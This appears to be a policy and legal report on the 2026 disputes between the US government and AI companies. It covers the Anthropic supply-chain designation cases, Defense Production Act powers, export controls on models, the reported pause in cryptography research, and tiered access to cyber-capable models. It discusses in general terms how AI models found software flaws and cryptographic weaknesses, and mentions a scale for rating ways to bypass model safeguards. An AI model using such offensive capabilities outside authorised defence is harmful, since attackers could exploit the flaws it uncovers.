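Henderson also pointed out that if declining to allow a use counts as "denying" it, as the majority held, then any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction necessarily creates the risk as soon as the Pentagon considers the restriction unreasonable. OpenAI controls its own safety software, so it would seem better able than Anthropic to deny the use of its model, yet the Pentagon accepted its terms. The two companies differ in whether the Pentagon agreed to the restriction. A supplier cannot know that in advance, so the statute, read this way, gives it little guidance on which terms are safe to propose.

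### Where the statutes differ and where the judges did

Although the rulings conflict on some points, each court could be right about its own statute. Lin asked whether Anthropic was an "adversary" that might "subvert" a system, while the D.C. Circuit asked whether it was a person that might "manipulate" a product. A company can meet the second test without meeting the first.

The broader definition also makes the Pentagon's behavior look more consistent. If the restrictions were the risk, an agreement to drop them would have removed it, so it was reasonable to keep negotiating, as Michael did when he emailed new contract language the day after the designation. That email made no sense if Anthropic was a potential saboteur. The same reasoning explains the threat to use the Defense Production Act and the six months of continued service. It is a weaker explanation for why the National Security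 Agency would take on a new Anthropic model.

The courts disagreed over due process partly because the two statutes differ. Section 4713 gives a company notice and a chance to respond but lets an agency postpone both in urgent cases. Section 3252 requires no advance notice, so Lin had to rely directly on the Constitution.

The statutes explain much less of the courts' disagreement about free speech, because both courts applied the same First Amendment and considered Michael's memorandum. Lin also reviewed the president's order and the ban on contractors, which went far beyond protecting military systems, and she treated their breadth as evidence of punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion, which is easier to explain as caution. But the memorandum cites both the contract terms and the hostile press statements as reasons, and the courts disagreed about which mattered.

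The two courts disagreed mostly about deference, meaning how readily a court accepts the government's own account. Lin agreed that officials deserve deference on national security, but she wanted an "articulable basis" for the fear of sabotage and compared the officials' stated reasons with their actions. The D.C. Circuit majority held that national security assessments call for "more deference," and that balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. Henderson's dissent suggests that deference does not fully explain the D.C. Circuit's decision, because she read the same § 4713 and thought it plainly did not cover Anthropic.

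Henderson's reading of the statute seems better. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious changes, and courts usually read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. The majority's best answer is that "extract data," also on the list, need not involve bad intent. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

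### The position in December 2026

| Action | Current effect |
|---|---|
| President's order to all agencies | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation and granted an injunction against agencies carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under § 3252 | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under § 4713 | In force |

The surviving designation is enough to keep Claude out of most of the Pentagon's systems, because § 4713 covers more technology than § 3252. The designation does not bind civilian agencies. A defense contractor may use Claude for unrelated business but not in its work for the Pentagon.

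On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's objection that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The Pentagon reconsidered the designation only after it had taken effect, and Anthropic received the outcome in June.

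The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings favoring the executive branch. Those cases show that the full court is willing to step in, but they give little idea of how often it declines to.

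In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. A final ruling normally replaces a preliminary injunction, so the government would have to appeal the August decision itself to get it reversed. If the Ninth Circuit then agreed with Lin about retaliation, two appeals courts would disagree about the same events, and the Supreme Court would have more reason to intervene.

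The Pentagon's 180 days to remove Claude ran out at the beginning of September, and it is unclear whether it met the deadline. Clearinghouse reports that the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. But during the summer the government's lawyers told Lin that nobody had yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and argued that the company therefore did not need an injunction. Anthropic had asked why the Pentagon would require six more months of service from a supplier it considered too dangerous for anyone else to use on defense work.

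The effect on Anthropic's business is also hard to measure. Before Lin's first injunction, more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted the company with concerns. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a rival model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. That forecast comes from an interested party and assumes that all the measures stay in force, but not all of them did. The government pointed to reports of Anthropic's growing revenue in April and June, but Lin gave them little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then.

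Other contractors may go further than the designation requires. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports advice from the law firm Blank Rome that contractors should assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A company that does both civilian and military work and keeps using Claude would have to prove that none of Claude's output was used in a defense project. Some firms will find it cheaper to drop the product, so an exclusion that Congress limited to government systems can partly bring about the wider boycott that Hegseth had no power to order.

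### What neither court decided

Both cases were about whether the government could lawfully exclude Anthropic, and neither court ruled on whether Claude is reliable enough to direct weapons. Lin recorded Anthropic's belief that Claude is not, but did not need to test that belief, because the First Amendment protects the company's right to express it whether or not it is correct. Katsas left the question of Claude's reliability to the Pentagon.

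The two courts also left open whether an agency may conduct surveillance by buying the location records of a million Americans and having an AI model profile them, so the meaning of "all lawful uses" is no clearer than it was in February.

Whichever side finally wins in court, the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude and Anthropic would not have to drop its two bans. Both statutes allow the government only to exclude a supplier, so to make the company supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, it would need a law that compels production, such as the Defense Production Act.

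## Legal powers to force a company to supply AI or to hold it back

The US government can probably order an AI company to deliver a model it already sells. Its power to remove a contract term is much less clear, and its power to make the company retrain the model is doubtful. Its powers to hold AI back also have gaps, because Congress wrote them for goods, patents and government secrets, not for research that companies fund themselves. In 2026 officials relied mostly on threats, letters and private requests, so courts have settled little about these powers.

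### How a priority order works

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers in the act's first title. The priority power lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other business. The broader power lets the president make a capable company accept a contract. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary.

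Government buyers routinely use the priority power, including for software. Under Commerce Department rules, the buyer marks an order with a delivery date and a rating, either DO or DX. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders. The company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. If it accepts, it must reschedule other work where necessary to deliver on time, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. A rated order for Claude could therefore oblige Anthropic to place rated orders for computing power with Amazon, and other customers of both companies might have to wait. The Act protects companies from lawsuits over delays caused by rated orders. Willful refusal is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

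The government has used the allocation power much less. During the Korean War, officials used it to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. Presidents have barely used it since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, whom Rozenshtein cites.

In 2023 President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers, which are in a separate title, to make AI companies report on training and safety tests. A company would therefore struggle to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, though a duty to report is far milder than an order to supply.

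### What Hegseth could have ordered

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without its two bans. An order for the existing model would have been the easiest to defend, but it would not have removed the bans. The Pentagon already had a working copy of Claude Gov, and an order for the next version would have brought the same two bans. The Act's rules forbid a supplier to give rated (priority) orders worse terms than comparable ordinary orders, but do not require better terms.

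Lawyers disagree about whether an order could have removed the bans from the contract. Under Commerce's rules, a company may reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment," unless Commerce directs otherwise. Anthropic could point out that both bans had always applied to the Pentagon and that commercial customers accept stricter terms. The rules also let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied," and Anthropic could argue that Claude without the bans is a product it does not sell. The government would answer that the model stays the same and only the terms change. It could also rely on the allocation power, which has very broad language about conditions. Rozenshtein thinks this breadth arguably favors the government, but agrees with another legal analyst, Charlie Bullock, that neither side has "a slam dunk."

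The history of the Defense Production Act supports the government's position. A copper producer ordered to supply a tank factory in 1951 could hardly have insisted that the army keep the tanks out of a particular battle. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons is different because it rests partly on a claim about what Claude can do reliably, like the load limit on a crane. Even so, an order could require Anthropic to supply Claude and leave the military responsible for using it beyond that limit.

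Scarcity is a harder problem for the government. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the president must find a material "scarce and critical" and show that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without real hardship in the civilian market. Hegseth's remark that the Pentagon had many other vendors would make this hard to show. The government could reply that the statute applies this requirement to control of the civilian market, not to an order for one customer.

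Retraining would be the hardest demand to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's one textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item. Baker replies that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make. Courts have also become more skeptical when officials find sweeping powers in vague laws, and the Supreme Court recently struck down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground.

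Rozenshtein compares a retraining order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests because Congress had chosen not to grant such authority. The FBI relied on a general statute about court orders, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion. The government would therefore start with a stronger case against Anthropic, but it might still lose if judges thought the order made the company build something contrary to its own product.

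A retraining order would also raise a free speech question. If deciding what a model will refuse to do is an editorial choice, an order to remove the refusals would make the company express values it rejects. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated some automated selection of content as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection goes. The government's best precedent is probably Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006). The Court held unanimously that Congress could require law schools to admit military recruiters, partly because nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for the schools'. Intelligence analysts who read Claude Gov's answers are similarly unlikely to take them for Anthropic's opinions. The speech argument is weaker still against an order that only removes a contract term, because the company would not have to change what the model says.

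Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) describe the threat as an attempt to make Anthropic "redesign the safety architecture of its product." That fits an order to retrain the model, but the Pentagon's stated demand was that the contract allow "all lawful uses." The two demands could become the same in practice if a model refused a task the contract allowed. A court would then find it difficult to supervise the remedy, because it is much harder to tell whether reluctant engineers have retrained a model as well as they could than whether a shipment of copper has arrived.

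If the government had issued an order, Anthropic would probably have obeyed under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and asked a court within days to suspend it. Baker observes that a company can be brought to agree simply because the government has such a power, but Anthropic was not. Lawfare reports that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by February 27, when it excluded Anthropic instead. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes a warning from two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, that using the Act this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it.

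### The steel seizure and government ownership

The leading case on how far a president can go without Congress is Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, which, like the Defense Production Act, dates from the Korean War. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it. The Defense Production Act then contained a procedure for taking property, but the government told the Court that it was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming."

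Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. A priority order for an existing model would fall in the strongest category. A retraining order would probably fall in the uncertain one, because the Act neither clearly allows nor clearly forbids it.

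A president who took a company's model outright would be in the weakest position. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that in 1953 Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire, along with its powers over prices, wages and labor disputes. To own a frontier company, the government would therefore need a new law or a willing seller. The Fifth Amendment would also require it to pay fair compensation, which would be enormous for a company as valuable as Anthropic. A copy of one model's weights should cost much less, but a court would have no market price on which to base the amount.

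Buying a stake is more realistic, because another part of the Defense Production Act already pays for loans, purchases and subsidies. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 included about $30.4 billion for work under the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service. A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would set conditions on using the Act for equity investments. Recent spending has instead gone to coal plants, power lines and a gas pipeline, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have used an increasingly broad idea of national defense to subsidize favored industries.

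A minority stake would not give the government much say over a company's usage policy. Amazon's and Google's large stakes in Anthropic, for example, carry no vote on general matters. The government would need to negotiate special rights along with its shares, so it would again be bargaining over terms.

### The Act's uncertain future in Congress

Most of the Act is temporary, and those parts lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress has since extended them to January 30, September 30 and now December 11, 2026. The latest extension is in the law that keeps federal agencies funded, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Section-by-Section*. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported on December 3 that Senate leaders hoped to combine another funding extension with the annual defense bill. That package would be an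 obvious place to renew the Act as well.

If the Defense Production Act lapses again, agencies will not be able to award new rated contracts. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains that they could arguably still place rated orders under some existing contracts. Unlike the power to compel supply, the Act's protection from lawsuits is permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

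The House Financial Services Committee approved the DPA Modernization Act 41–0 on April 15. The bill would renew the law until September 2031 and let the president use the priority power only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit would be weaker than it sounds, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are usually in force at once. The bill would also leave open whether an order can remove a contract term. No senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August.

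### Export controls on models

Export law is the most powerful tool officials have used so far to hold AI back. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first US rule to require licenses for exporting the weights of advanced AI models. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and exempted published weights. Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation," according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). A year later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described the rule as subject to a policy of non-enforcement.

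Even if it had been in force, the rule would not have covered most use of AI by foreigners, because a customer who sends questions to a model over the internet never receives its weights. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was much broader because it covered access to the models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued that order on June 12, 2026, as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that certain exports need a license. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters about computer chips bound for China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

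Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a license when goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for that concern, but see no precedent for using the regulation to cover all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

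They also doubt that using a model remotely counts as an export. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software on someone else's computers is generally not an export, and that advice was still on its website in June. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The administration's best answer is that a rule about physical transfer makes little sense when a foreign intelligence service can rent the same ability by the hour. That is a good reason to change the law, but it gives less support to the claim that current law already covers remote access.

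S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not have to. He may be right about such letters in general, but the part of the 2018 law that Lutnick cited also sets up an interagency process, with public comment, for identifying emerging technologies.

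Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside. Congress has exempted export control decisions from most ordinary court review, so a challenger has to argue that the department went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion argued, among other things, that the letter exceeded the department's authority. On June 26, Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction, and four days later he withdrew all the controls. He attributed the withdrawal to a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). After the withdrawal, a court had much less reason to decide whether the letter had been lawful.

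Neither model now needs a license, and the government does not enforce any general control on model weights. However, Commerce has not given up its claim to control access, so another company could receive a similar letter. Such letters are binding, but they are harder to predict than ordinary licensing, which relies on a published list.

China's commerce ministry proposed new rules on AI exports on October 16, 2026. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, which is the kind of access that the American letter cut off. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and promises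 simpler licensing for open-source exports, which matters because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The Chinese approach is more predictable than the American one because companies can read the list before it becomes final, though they must meanwhile register exports of the listed technologies in advance. It is no more independent, because the ministry would both write the list and apply it.

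### Secrecy orders, classification and the right to publish

US export rules generally do not cover published information, so they do little to stop a company from publishing its findings. The government has two older ways to keep technical knowledge secret, and both depend on some connection with the government.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret when a defense agency considers its disclosure harmful. The order can cover work the inventor paid for, and it lasts a year but can be renewed without limit. Inventors who comply can claim compensation, but they can lose the patent if they violate the order. An agency normally learns of an invention from a patent application, so the patent office has no application to act on when a company keeps its training methods as trade secrets or publishes a mathematical result without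 trying to patent it.

Classification is a narrower power still, because the executive order behind it lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. Work that Anthropic does for an intelligence agency can qualify, but its own research usually does not. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, which is secret under the Atomic Energy Act no matter who develops it. Congress has passed no similar law for AI or cryptography.

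The government could seek a court order against publication, but the First Amendment makes one very hard to get. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage." In 1979 a federal judge, relying partly on the Atomic Energy Act, did block a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government abandoned the case about six months later, after other publications had printed similar material.

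A paper with working instructions for breaking the encryption banks use would be closer to the bomb article than to the Pentagon Papers. It is unclear whether an AI model's weights count as speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Model weights are billions of numbers that people don't read for ideas, but publishing them lets researchers study how a model works.

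### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* disclosed two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. The more serious one effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand future quantum computers and a candidate for a US standard. The other improved an existing attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model took about 60 hours on HAWK, and neither attack threatened a system in use, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

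Publication worked well in this case. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme to see whether it recovers the keys. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. The US standards process exists to expose bad designs before anyone depends on them.

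Later discoveries concerned encryption already in use, so publishing them could help attackers before defenders had time to change systems. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's AI testing center that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken the main encryption systems, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The New York Times reported that the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

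| Step | Who decided | Known authority |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the attack on HAWK, July 28 | Anthropic | Its own choice |
| Withdrawing HAWK, July 29 | HAWK's designers | Their own choice |
| Telling the government about later progress | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Apparently voluntary |
| Asking for a pause | The Trump administration, reportedly through the NSA, which disputes the reports | None made public |
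| Urging faster adoption of new encryption, early December | The NSA | Its responsibility for the security of sensitive government networks; advice only for everyone else |
| Announcing the weaknesses but withholding the methods, December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI, after consulting the government | Their own choice |

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI did not name any algorithms. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They also said they would finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027. They did not announce a pause, and VandeHei could not determine whether all the companies had agreed to one.

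If the NSA did ask for a pause, it probably had no good legal way to order one. A secrecy order requires a patent application, and classification requires government involvement in the work. Export controls might keep the findings from foreign employees, but would not stop American researchers from continuing. A court might block publication of a working attack, but the NSA reportedly asked for the research itself to stop. The suggested small team could have changed the legal position, since results are easier to classify when researchers produce them under the agency's direction.

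A request from this government still puts pressure on the companies, because they want its contracts and Anthropic had seen in June how quickly the Commerce Department could shut down a product. The companies also had good reason to be careful anyway, since their businesses depend on the same encryption as everyone else's. Without knowing what officials said, outsiders cannot tell how much of the companies' restraint was voluntary.

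VandeHei calls the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking," which seems right about withholding the methods. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime." If that is accurate, companies are following decisions that have no basis in a published rule and that nobody outside can challenge. The NSA is also an awkward choice to make such decisions alone, because it both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes. It may want to use the same weakness it wants to hide from China.

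### The precedent of the 1970s

The NSA had a similar dispute with university researchers half a century earlier. In 1976 and 1977, academics published the ideas behind public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The agency had long had cryptography largely to itself. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that discussing such work at international meetings might break arms export rules. The agency said Meyer had acted alone. At a conference that October, Professor Martin Hellman followed the advice of Stanford's lawyers and presented two students' papers to spare the students the legal risk.

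The government then tried secrecy orders, imposing them in 1978 on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on a group of inventors in Seattle led by Carl Nicolai. It lifted both within months, after protests. That year the Justice Department also concluded that it was unconstitutional to use the arms export rules to require licenses to publish private cryptographic research.

Because its legal position was so weak, the NSA turned to persuasion. Its director, Bobby Inman, met critics and asked for a dialogue, and the American Council on Education assembled a group of academics and NSA representatives. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes, an advisory committee could consider disagreements, and the author would make the final decision. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because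 he thought even voluntary review would restrain research.

Unlike the reported request of 2026, that arrangement had public terms and someone other than the NSA to consider disagreements, and everybody knew that the author could refuse. It also suited people whose careers depended on publishing, so the agency had to justify each delay. AI companies gain much less from publishing and may profit from keeping a method secret, so secrecy is easier to arrange with them, even when other people would benefit from knowing the method.

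The review worked differently when the researcher's employer did business with the government. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented, wrote a paper on new ciphers while working at Xerox. Xerox sent the paper to the NSA and decided not to publish it after the NSA objected. An outside reader passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

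## How companies decide who gets a dangerous capability

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to organizations it had picked, under a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a model as good at breaking it. No law required the company to restrict the model or specified which organizations should get it. In a restricted release of this kind, the developer finds a dangerous ability, rates the danger, then chooses recipients, sets conditions, and later widens or ends access. Anthropic made nearly all of these decisions itself in April, but by the fall the US government had a part in several of them.

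### How Anthropic chose the first recipients

Anthropic discovered the ability by testing the model on real software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

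Anthropic judged from these results and Mythos Preview's benchmark scores that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. It decided not to offer the model to the public, and planned to develop safeguards on a less dangerous model first. A less cautious company with the same results could have released the model.

Anthropic named eleven partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom; the networking and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 organizations, mostly unnamed, that build or maintain critical software. It chose them because a very large share of the world's computers run their code. Maintainers of open-source software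 could apply through an existing program, but Anthropic published no criteria for other organizations.

The partners could use the model for defensive work and agreed to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

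US agencies knew about the model before the launch, but it is unclear when Anthropic first briefed them. Its announcement mentions "ongoing discussions" with officials but gives no dates. The National Security Agency soon had access, but CISA still lacked it two weeks later. The government was partly responsible for the delay for civilian agencies. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that many federal technology leaders were complaining privately that the White House cyber director's office had not told them enough about how to get and use the model.

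| Date (2026) | Who could use Mythos | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organizations | Anthropic |
| June 2 | About 150 more organizations | Anthropic, after talks with the US government |
| June 12 | No customers, in the case of the new Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department barred foreigners, and Anthropic then switched the model off for everyone |
| June 26 | More than 100 US companies and agencies | The Commerce Department |
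| After June 30 | Approved US organizations at first | Unclear, because Commerce had withdrawn its order |
| October 6 | Anyone who qualifies for one of three tiers | Anthropic, with the US government for the highest tier |

### How the White House tried to influence access

The White House first tried persuasion, telling Anthropic in spring 2026 that it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organizations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes this to an anonymous official who spoke to Bloomberg, and says the administration was concerned about security and computing capacity. Officials may have feared that more users would slow the government's own work. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing new participants with the government, according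 to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

The White House had no obvious legal power to veto the expansion. About a month later, Anthropic added some 150 organizations, more than twice the number the White House had objected to. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government for several weeks beforehand, so officials had either changed their minds or obtained conditions that neither side has published.

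The administration was also asking for access to Mythos, which probably weakened its position in telling Anthropic who else could have the model. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) describes talks in mid-April about using the model across the federal government, while the Pentagon was trying to exclude the company. Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that week to discuss it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

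That changed in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. The government intervened three days after the release was announced, even though, according to Anthropic, it had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

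When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways to bypass a model's safeguards. These commitments are voluntary, though the shutdown gave the company a strong reason to make them.

### From invitations to applications

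From the start, OpenAI asked people to apply for access, whereas Anthropic had invited a small group. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* program offered vetted users models that refuse fewer security tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company aims to use "objective criteria and methods," including identity checks, to make advanced abilities available to legitimate defenders of all sizes. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* also set aside $10 million in usage credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

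Anthropic and OpenAI now use similar methods. On October 6 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to cover its Mythos models, with three levels of access. OpenAI has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and requires separate approval for its most specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber.

| Tier | Main uses | Who may apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
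| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks, building tools for them | Organizations, with up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organizations, with up to 25 users | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Similar to Defense Access | Organizations and adults applying individually | Not stated |
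| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security testing and research | Organizations | Not stated |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists what each kind of applicant must show. For example, a small testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognized certificates, public information about its services and proof of recent work. Users normally have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic can therefore see how these customers use its models, which it never could with the Pentagon's Claude Gov.

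OpenAI's criteria are vaguer. The company weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem," a standard that could favor large firms or justify almost any decision. OpenAI keeps its ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue users, so a researcher working alone cannot get the less restricted version by applying.

Publishing the criteria meets one requirement of fair adjudication, that people can know the rule beforehand, but Anthropic still applies the rule itself. It can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Applicants it turns down can try again after seven days, but Anthropic describes no way to appeal to anyone else. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier, so Anthropic's earlier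 choices still affect who has access.

### Removing an ability before publishing the weights

A developer of open-weight models cannot choose its users, so it has to decide what to leave out of the model. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, Moonshot AI noticed that the model was getting steadily better at attacking software. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in later reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

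Moonshot then compared the two versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defenses switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The unreduced version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0 percent.

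The removal lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score from 90.5 to 81 percent, which doubled its failure rate but left most of the ability in place. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33.3 percent, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from ordinary programming skill, since a model that understands code well enough to repair it can also work out how it breaks. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model further on the kind of material Moonshot took out.

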